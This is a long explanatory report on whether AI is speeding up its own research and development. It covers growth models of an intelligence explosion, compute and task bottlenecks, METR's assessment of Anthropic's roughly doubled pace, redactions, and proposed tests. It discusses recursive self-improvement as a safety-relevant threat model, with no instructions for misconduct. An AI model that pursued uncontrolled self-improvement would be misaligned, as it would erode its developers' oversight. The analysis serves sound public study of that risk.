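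Better estimates exist for particular fields. The table combines figures that Forethought took from the research group Epoch AI with figures collected or calculated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
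| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgment. It thought that counting improvements made after a model's main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities as well as efficiency could perhaps double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had ever more computing power, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth. These adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so the data do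 not show whether the true value is above or below 1.

Even the raw growth rates are in dispute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. They list estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5 times for the main training of small models to 10 times for all software improvements together. If effort triples, those gains imply an r from 0.4 to 2.1. They use a threefold gain themselves, which makes r exactly 1.

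If r is well above 1, AI progress would speed up dramatically. Using estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other bottlenecks.

Automation could still bring rapid and dangerous progress if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. At first, this would be hard to distinguish from an explosion, although progress would already be slowing.

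### How long one round takes

The equation assumes that better software starts to improve research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company has to build the improvement into a model, then train, test and deploy that model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026) calls the time it takes to complete the loop once the "generation time", and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

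In the simplest hyperbolic equation, dA/dt = A², if A starts at 1 and feedback is instantaneous, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but A is always finite because only finitely many rounds have taken place by any date.

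For A to reach infinity on a particular date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the rounds have a finite total length. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit into one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit. The size of each round's gain matters surprisingly little. Even enormous gains are not enough if the rounds shorten too slowly, and if the rounds shorten fast enough, small and diminishing gains are enough as long as their total grows without limit.

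The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. If AIs took over the work of doubling chip speeds, each doubling would also make them work twice as fast. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the formula would give infinite speed after four years. But new chips require new manufacturing equipment and often new factories, which would not take half as long to build just because the designers thought twice as fast.

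Earlier models mostly overlooked a class of growth between exponential and hyperbolic, in which the percentage growth rate rises for ever but A never becomes infinite. Suppose that AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would be about 300 times its starting level after one year and about 80 million times after two, but still finite on every later date. This class is a narrow special case when the equation ignores the generation time, but including that time makes it the normal result of accelerating growth and makes growth towards a vertical asymptote the exception.

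This result should be little reassurance to anyone worried about the speed of change, since an 80-millionfold increase would be as disruptive as a formula heading for infinity. It matters more for the shape of the curve. If the generation time has a minimum, progress might first speed up as AI replaces people and rounds get shorter, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this sequence as plausible. The acceleration would come from switching from human to machine speed, so it would end when the switch was complete.

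The minimum time depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this is a small part of AI research, and the gains would soon run out. Preparing and training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Forethought suggested in an earlier paper that companies could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. This would work for a while, but testing and deployment also take time, and a company that always chose speed over size would give up much of the gain in ability.

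The August paper also limits what evidence about r can prove. Measurements over a few years show r only for the range of A in those years, but a lasting explosion depends on r over all the later doublings. An r well above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall next year. A slow stretch could also end if AI learned to do a part of the research that had held everything else back.

### Ideas that get harder to find

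In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

Thorstad's closest example to AI is the semiconductor industry. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put about 18 times as much research effort into it. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

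Ideas do get harder to find, but the model already includes this as b. An explosion depends on how quickly they get harder to find compared with how quickly the workforce grows, and the semiconductor figures are surprisingly favourable. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21 or 22 doublings, while the eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 5, which is also Forethought's estimate for the graphics chips used in AI. So one of the most famous examples of ideas getting harder to find has returns far above the threshold for an explosion, but no explosion occurred because better chips did not produce more chip engineers.

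Genewein and colleagues instead point out that a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. This understates the problem, because the eighteenfold increase was enough for four decades of progress at human speed, and faster progress would also use up the easy ideas faster. A fair comparison would use the effort needed for each doubling, which r measures.

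Thorstad is more convincing when he questions how long high returns can last. An explosion that carried AI far beyond people would require r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and evidence from one period cannot show that it will. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software nears the best possible for a given set of chips. It argues that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while r is still high. By the same reasoning, an explosion becomes less likely if human researchers find more of the easy gains before full automation.

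Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in programs' ratings. But these ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise means exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on whether it is measured by ratings or odds. The intelligence explosion argument depends on how much each gain helps with AI research, and chess ratings are poor evidence of that on any scale.

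### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

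How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and only the amount of thinking grows.

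| Increase in thinking | Research effort, elasticity of 2 | Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 million times | 250,000 times | just under 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the research effort. R would stop rising with A, and progress would slow as ideas ran out. An elasticity of 1, the borderline case, raises the threshold for r. If thinking had a weight of one half, doubling it would multiply research effort by only 1.4, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

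Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that computing power and research labour were substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements, with an elasticity below 1, in a version that allowed for the growing size of leading models. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do.

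Nobody had settled this by late 2026. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, and companies could still learn a good deal from the answers.

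Forethought gives several reasons to think that automated researchers could keep making progress with fixed hardware. More efficient software makes each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With plenty of automated labor, companies could check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

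The first of these replies is persuasive only if small experiments stay informative. Some improvements work only at large scale, and Forethought acknowledges that researchers may have found easy gains at each new scale because nobody had worked there before. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. On fixed hardware, researchers would lose this source of easy gains. The computing bottleneck therefore seems a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns, because an r above 1 does not overcome it.

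A real company would also buy more chips during an intelligence explosion. Better AI would earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips, which would help produce better AI. This makes acceleration more likely than the fixed-hardware model implies, but it would be slower than acceleration driven by software alone because it would depend on how quickly the company could earn money and factories could make chips.

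### Tasks left to people

A single task that AI cannot do may also delay the rest. As shown earlier, automating 90% of the work makes a project at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue that an explosion requires removing every major bottleneck.

Tadepalli tests this objection with a model that splits research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, it does its existing tasks more efficiently and takes on new ones. Any cap on research effort depends on the share of tasks left to people and on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If extra work cannot make up for it at all, AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise research effort at most tenfold, as Thorstad's arithmetic implies. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the cap is about 370-fold. The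 tenfold limit is therefore the most pessimistic case, although nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research.

An explosion in this model requires the share of tasks left to people to keep shrinking fast enough, though it doesn't have to reach zero. Efficiency also has to keep rising, because otherwise a fixed number of automated researchers would have to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

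Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking on new tasks. The second figure is based on METR's time horizons and on how long its test tasks take people. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. That share is probably too high, since METR's tasks are tidier than much real research and may leave out the work that is hardest to hand over to AI.

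Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Slow gains in efficiency were the only obstacle in 37% of the simulations, and slow progress in taking on new tasks was the only obstacle in 7%. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, which may be the most useful result. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it could show an explosion that a shortage of chips would prevent.

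Separating the tasks also exposes a weakness in the simple model, which treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly says the simple model describes an efficiency or labour explosion, in which AI gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent. The model could underestimate AI progress because it leaves out automated researchers' work on making AI more intelligent, or overestimate it if no number of mediocre researchers can find the ideas that matter.

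Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder outcome, a temporary growth spurt. Suppose two parts of a training process use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power that part needs to almost nothing, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate, perhaps sharply, and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. AI could also become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming equally good at work outside AI research. A chart of AI progress might then show several bursts of acceleration, and people could mistake any of them for the start of an explosion.

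### Technologies that helped to improve themselves

Feedback of this kind is older than computers. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machinists used lathes to cut accurate screws for more accurate lathes. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies involve feedback in some form, so the fact that AI helps to build AI is not by itself a reason to expect an explosion.

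Several other premises of the argument are also true of other technologies. Many industries use revenue from current products to develop better ones. High returns to research are not unique to AI, since chips seem to have had higher returns than AI software. And every technology has some room to improve before it reaches its limits.

AI differs from chips mainly in how much of the research it could do, since people still did most of the research on chips. If r for chips was about 5, progress would have accelerated even without more engineers as long as the feedback loop had a weight of more than a fifth, meaning that each doubling of chip performance raised research effort by more than about 15%. Moore's law never accelerated like this, so either the feedback was weaker or r was lower than it looks, because some of the gains credited to engineers came from their computers. An AI system that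 could do nearly every part of AI research would bring the weight close to 1.

The loop could also be much faster, because improving software doesn't require building a new factory. This speed advantage is smaller for improvements that require a long training run, and it disappears for those that require new hardware.

These differences hold only if automated researchers can make progress without many more chips for experiments. If they cannot, AI research is more like chip research than it appears, because physical equipment limits what extra thinking can achieve. The difference in how much work AI can take over must also be very large. With an r of 1.2, the weight of AI's contribution must exceed 83% before progress can accelerate on its own. At 80%, AI would make research much faster than it is today, but each doubling would still take slightly longer than the one before unless companies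 kept adding people or chips, as the semiconductor industry has done for half a century.

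## Is AI speeding up its own development, and by how much?

AI progressed faster in 2026 than in earlier years, probably in part because of AI itself. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and one year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating.

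### The pace of progress

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons on 20 November 2026, after the leading models became too good for the old tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

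Exponential improvement can be very fast while its doubling time stays the same. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would become nearly 70 hours by November. A modest change in pace since then would be hard to detect, because the update adds new tasks whose lengths are estimates.

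The update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may be difficult to define and take months to confirm. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weaker results on open-ended tasks.

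AI research includes both kinds of work, so progress on checkable tasks may make AI seem closer to doing all of it than it is. But a score of zero could mean that the models are very bad at designing evaluations or that they are close to producing a useful one. METR will have to repeat the test to find out how quickly they are improving.

Automatic checks can also overstate AI's programming ability. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

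### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons show how fast AI is improving but not why. To study the cause, METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

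The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
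| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in a single year.

The figure for all developers may be lower than Anthropic's because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for all developers may be the misleading one. METR does not choose between these explanations, so the case for a doubled pace is much weaker for the whole industry than for Anthropic.

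The result also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI looks for acceleration in four versions of its data. One includes only models that beat every earlier model, and another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR could also use unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, could explain the results from public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

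#### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic had just started to train much larger models. Other explanations remain possible, such as more staff, more experiments or an unusually good run of ideas.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first rose in late 2025.

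The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI caused about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the estimate for all developers, the same 80% would give about 1.3. If AI caused only half of that smaller speed-up, the figure would be 1.2. AI would be speeding up its own development in all these cases, but by anywhere from about 20% to about 70%.

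A speed-up of 1.7 times surprised some people who study the question. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The forecasting model that Lifland and colleagues had used less than three months earlier gave at most a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more in November.

METR says AI cannot yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

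#### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of performance, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

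The redactions matter most for the 80% figure. Readers can see the index's estimated growth but not why METR credits most of the recent acceleration to AI. They also cannot check METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats that finding as one of the main results. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

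METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would for an ordinary scientific result, though nothing here shows that its judgment is wrong.

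Anthropic has a commercial reason to encourage the belief that its AI is speeding up research, but in August it claimed less in public than in private. According to the public version of its risk report, AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

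The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. To meet it, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

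### From more code to more progress

Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code instead of its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

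A simple version of the calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose coding has a weight of one third in research output, and everything else has a weight of two thirds. Eight times as much code would then double research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of that code were worthless, the amount of useful code would rise only fourfold, and research output would rise by about 60%.

Doubling each researcher's output would still not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. The table shows the eightfold increase carried through the remaining steps. It assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. The last step uses Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors of 3 for algorithms and 3.75 for hardware.

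| Quantity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times |
| Research output per researcher | 2 times |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.4 times |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.2 times |

The amount of code could therefore increase eightfold while AI progress speeds up by only about a fifth. The calculation leaves out anything AI does besides writing code, such as suggesting ideas or analysing results.

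Cotra works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubled pace to how much faster researchers must be working. If hardware is still growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, researchers' work must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

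She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She compares it to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help much more than ten times as many staff, since people in a large team get in one another's way.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but believed the tools had made them faster.

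That trial is now out of date. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026, but calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR had cut the pay for participants from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also had trouble measuring how long each task took when developers ran several AI agents at once.

Cotra's result also depends heavily on the assumed overall speed-up. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same method, with the growth factors from the table, implies that AI multiplied researchers' work by between six and seven, before the adjustment for easier ideas. If the speed-up was 1.2 times, the multiple is only about two. The estimates from code and from METR's index are therefore compatible only if AI does much more for Anthropic's researchers than write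 code, or if AI caused less of the speed-up than METR guesses.

### Choosing experiments

AI could also speed up research by getting more out of each experiment. This would matter most in the pessimistic case described earlier, where even unlimited thinking would only double research effort. Progress in algorithms could then speed up 2.5 times only if AI also made better use of the computing power for experiments.

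If AI chose experiments so well that researchers learned twice as much from the same computing power, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of chips for experiments. With equal weights for experiments and researchers' work, algorithmic progress would be about 40% faster, even if AI did nothing else. The shortage of chips would also be a less serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

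Models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which gives some reason for doubt, since designing a useful evaluation also requires judging what is worth measuring. But a model that is poor at choosing goals could still be excellent at finding the next experiment towards a given goal.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. In September 2026 he estimated that this feedback would have to become about five to ten times stronger before it could keep progress going by itself, and stronger still before progress could accelerate out of control. He thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that the returns to further improvement fall sharply, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

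To see what this estimate means, suppose researchers make AI 10% better, and the better AI then speeds up research enough to produce another 2%. The feedback loop's strength is 0.2, because each gain leads to a further gain one fifth as large. The 2% then leads to 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. At a strength of 1, each gain would produce another of the same size, and progress could continue without outside help. Progress would accelerate at strengths above 1.

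If the loop must be five to ten times stronger to reach 1, its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2. In the growth model, this strength is r multiplied by the weight of AI's contribution to research. A loop can therefore be weak because new ideas are hard to find or because people and chips still contribute most of what research needs.

A weak feedback loop still speeds up progress. If outside inputs such as staff and chips grow steadily, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s).

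| Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no loop | How much stronger it must become to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | No limit | Already strong enough |

Naam's estimate therefore implies a pace only about 10% to 25% faster than without AI's help. METR's central figures, published six weeks later, imply about 70%. If that were the loop's lasting effect, its strength would be about 0.4, and it would have to become about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. METR's assessment suggests that Naam's estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that the loop has reached that threshold.

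This comparison is rough, because the formula describes the pace after the loop has settled. Companies have only recently begun to give AI much of the research, and a sudden increase in its contribution could cause a burst of progress larger than the lasting effect. The lower figures also fit Naam's view fairly well, because a speedup of only 1.2 or 1.3 times would mean the loop's strength is about 0.2.

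### Benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam's November essay draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For comparison, he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate, which gave 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, so the internal time horizons were only about 12 and 9 minutes.

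The ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier are fairer because they compare the companies' figures with estimates for the same models. AI 2027, Kokotajlo and others' forecast of an imminent intelligence explosion, does worse on Naam's comparison, with time horizons 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

Part of the gap arises because METR compares AI with skilled people who are new to a project. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Someone who knows a company's code might finish in ten minutes what takes a newcomer several hours, so a task that is long on METR's scale can be short on OpenAI's or Google's.

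Naam has replied to three objections to his essay, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. This matters because his comparison relies on converting index scores into time horizons that METR had not measured. If the conversion overstates those horizons, part of the gap does not reflect a difference between benchmarks and real work. But that would not explain why the internal figures grew slowly, because they do not depend on the index.

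Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. To account for the whole 33-fold gap, it would have to be about a year and a half ahead, assuming tenfold growth a year. The companies' public models are much closer than that. But Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check. Naam thinks it is irresponsible for Anthropic to warn of a dramatic acceleration while withholding the evidence, and wants it to be as open as OpenAI.

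The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. This may be the most important objection for time horizons measured at an 80% success rate. If 10% of tasks are impossible, AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 15% are impossible, it has to succeed at 94%, and if more than 20% are, no AI could reach 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore make the time horizon look short and slow to grow, even for a very capable model. A time horizon measured at 50% would be less sensitive to this problem.

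Despite these objections, the internal data are good evidence that AI cannot yet reliably do long stretches of real research without help. They do not show that AI has little effect on research, because an engineer who gives AI dozens of short tasks a day, and can quickly tell which ones failed, might work much faster.

Narayanan argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks is not the same as automating research. A researcher who delegates still decides which question to study, divides it into tasks, checks the results and works out what they mean. AI could take over more and more tasks while people kept doing this work, and the human work would then limit how much further research could speed up. METR's finding that AI does not yet make major autonomous contributions supports his argument, as does its result on designing evaluations.

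Even if Narayanan is right, AI could still double the pace of research, because delegating work to it can speed research up a great deal. But his argument is a reason to doubt that the next doubling would come as easily. The argument would be weaker if AI became better than people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which people still do themselves when they delegate.

### What a doubled pace shows

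If METR is right, AI can already have a large effect on AI research while people remain in charge of the research. That is new, and it counts against the claim that feedback from AI will stay too small to matter. But the finding covers only one company and tasks with clear answers, and METR says it is uncertain how those tasks relate to ability in the wider world.

A pace that has doubled may not keep doubling. Better tools can speed up an industry once, after which it grows at its old rate or at a higher but constant one. The table shows three possible futures that all start from the same result for the past year, with progress measured in years at the old pace.

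| Possible future | Year to October 2026 | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up, after which the old pace returns | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady exponential growth at a faster rate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Start of an explosion, with the pace doubling every year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Comparing the two halves of the past year does not help much. In the explosive case, AI would have made about 0.8 years of progress in the first six months and 1.2 years in the second. At a constant pace, it would have made 1 year of progress in each half. METR's interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8 years of progress, so its data could not reliably detect such a small difference.

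AI would have to keep contributing more to research to sustain the faster pace. Cotra points out that companies used to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas partly by hiring more people. At twice the pace, ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, but hiring has not doubled. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow, even though AI would still be doing much of the research.

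Lifland and colleagues expect the acceleration to continue. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of their methods gives a date before the end of 2027 even if the pace rises no further. Another, which extends the speed-ups that staff report, gives mid-2028.

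These forecasts are not independent evidence of an explosion. METR's assessment was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds, so if the 1.9 or the 80% is too high, the forecasts are probably too early. Some also extend trends in employees' own reports, and METR's programming trial gives us reason to distrust such reports. The forecasts do show that a dramatic change might not require an explosion, because another year or two at the present pace could be enough.

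### Observations that would settle it

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement in October 2027. If its proportional error stayed the same, a true figure of 1 would probably give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.5, a true figure of 2 between 1.6 and 2.9, and a true figure of 4 between 3.2 and 5.9. These ranges do not overlap, so one more year might be enough to tell the three cases apart. METR would need harder benchmarks, because the leading models are close to answering every question on the current ones correctly, and it would have to include unreleased models again.

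A slowdown in spending would test the loop more directly. While spending grows quickly, AI can progress rapidly whether or not the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. If companies bought chips more slowly and AI kept improving at the same pace or faster, automated research would be making up for the missing hardware. If progress slowed about as much as spending did, the loop would still be too weak to sustain itself.

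*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the most explosive kind of growth is possible only if the time between generations of AI falls rapidly towards zero. Companies release new versions of their models every few weeks or months, but many of these are small improvements to an existing model. A better measure would be how long a company takes to turn a new research idea into a trained model that its own researchers use. If that time stopped falling, we could rule out the most explosive kind of growth.

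If AI is taking over research, its judgment and real work should also improve. METR's staff would start to find AI-designed evaluations useful, and OpenAI's internal time horizon would rise from minutes to days. If benchmark scores kept climbing while these stayed almost flat, Narayanan's distinction between delegation and automation would look right. If AI is speeding up research in general, the effect should spread to other companies as their models improve, and the figure for all developers should rise from 1.4 towards Anthropic's. If it stays at 1.4, Anthropic's higher figure is more likely due to something particular to the company or its index.

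None of these observations would directly show how much of the progress AI had caused. A company could measure this by giving randomly chosen research teams a new model a few weeks before the others and comparing what the two groups achieved. The teams that had to wait would lose some time. The company could publish the size of the effect without revealing methods it wants to keep from competitors.
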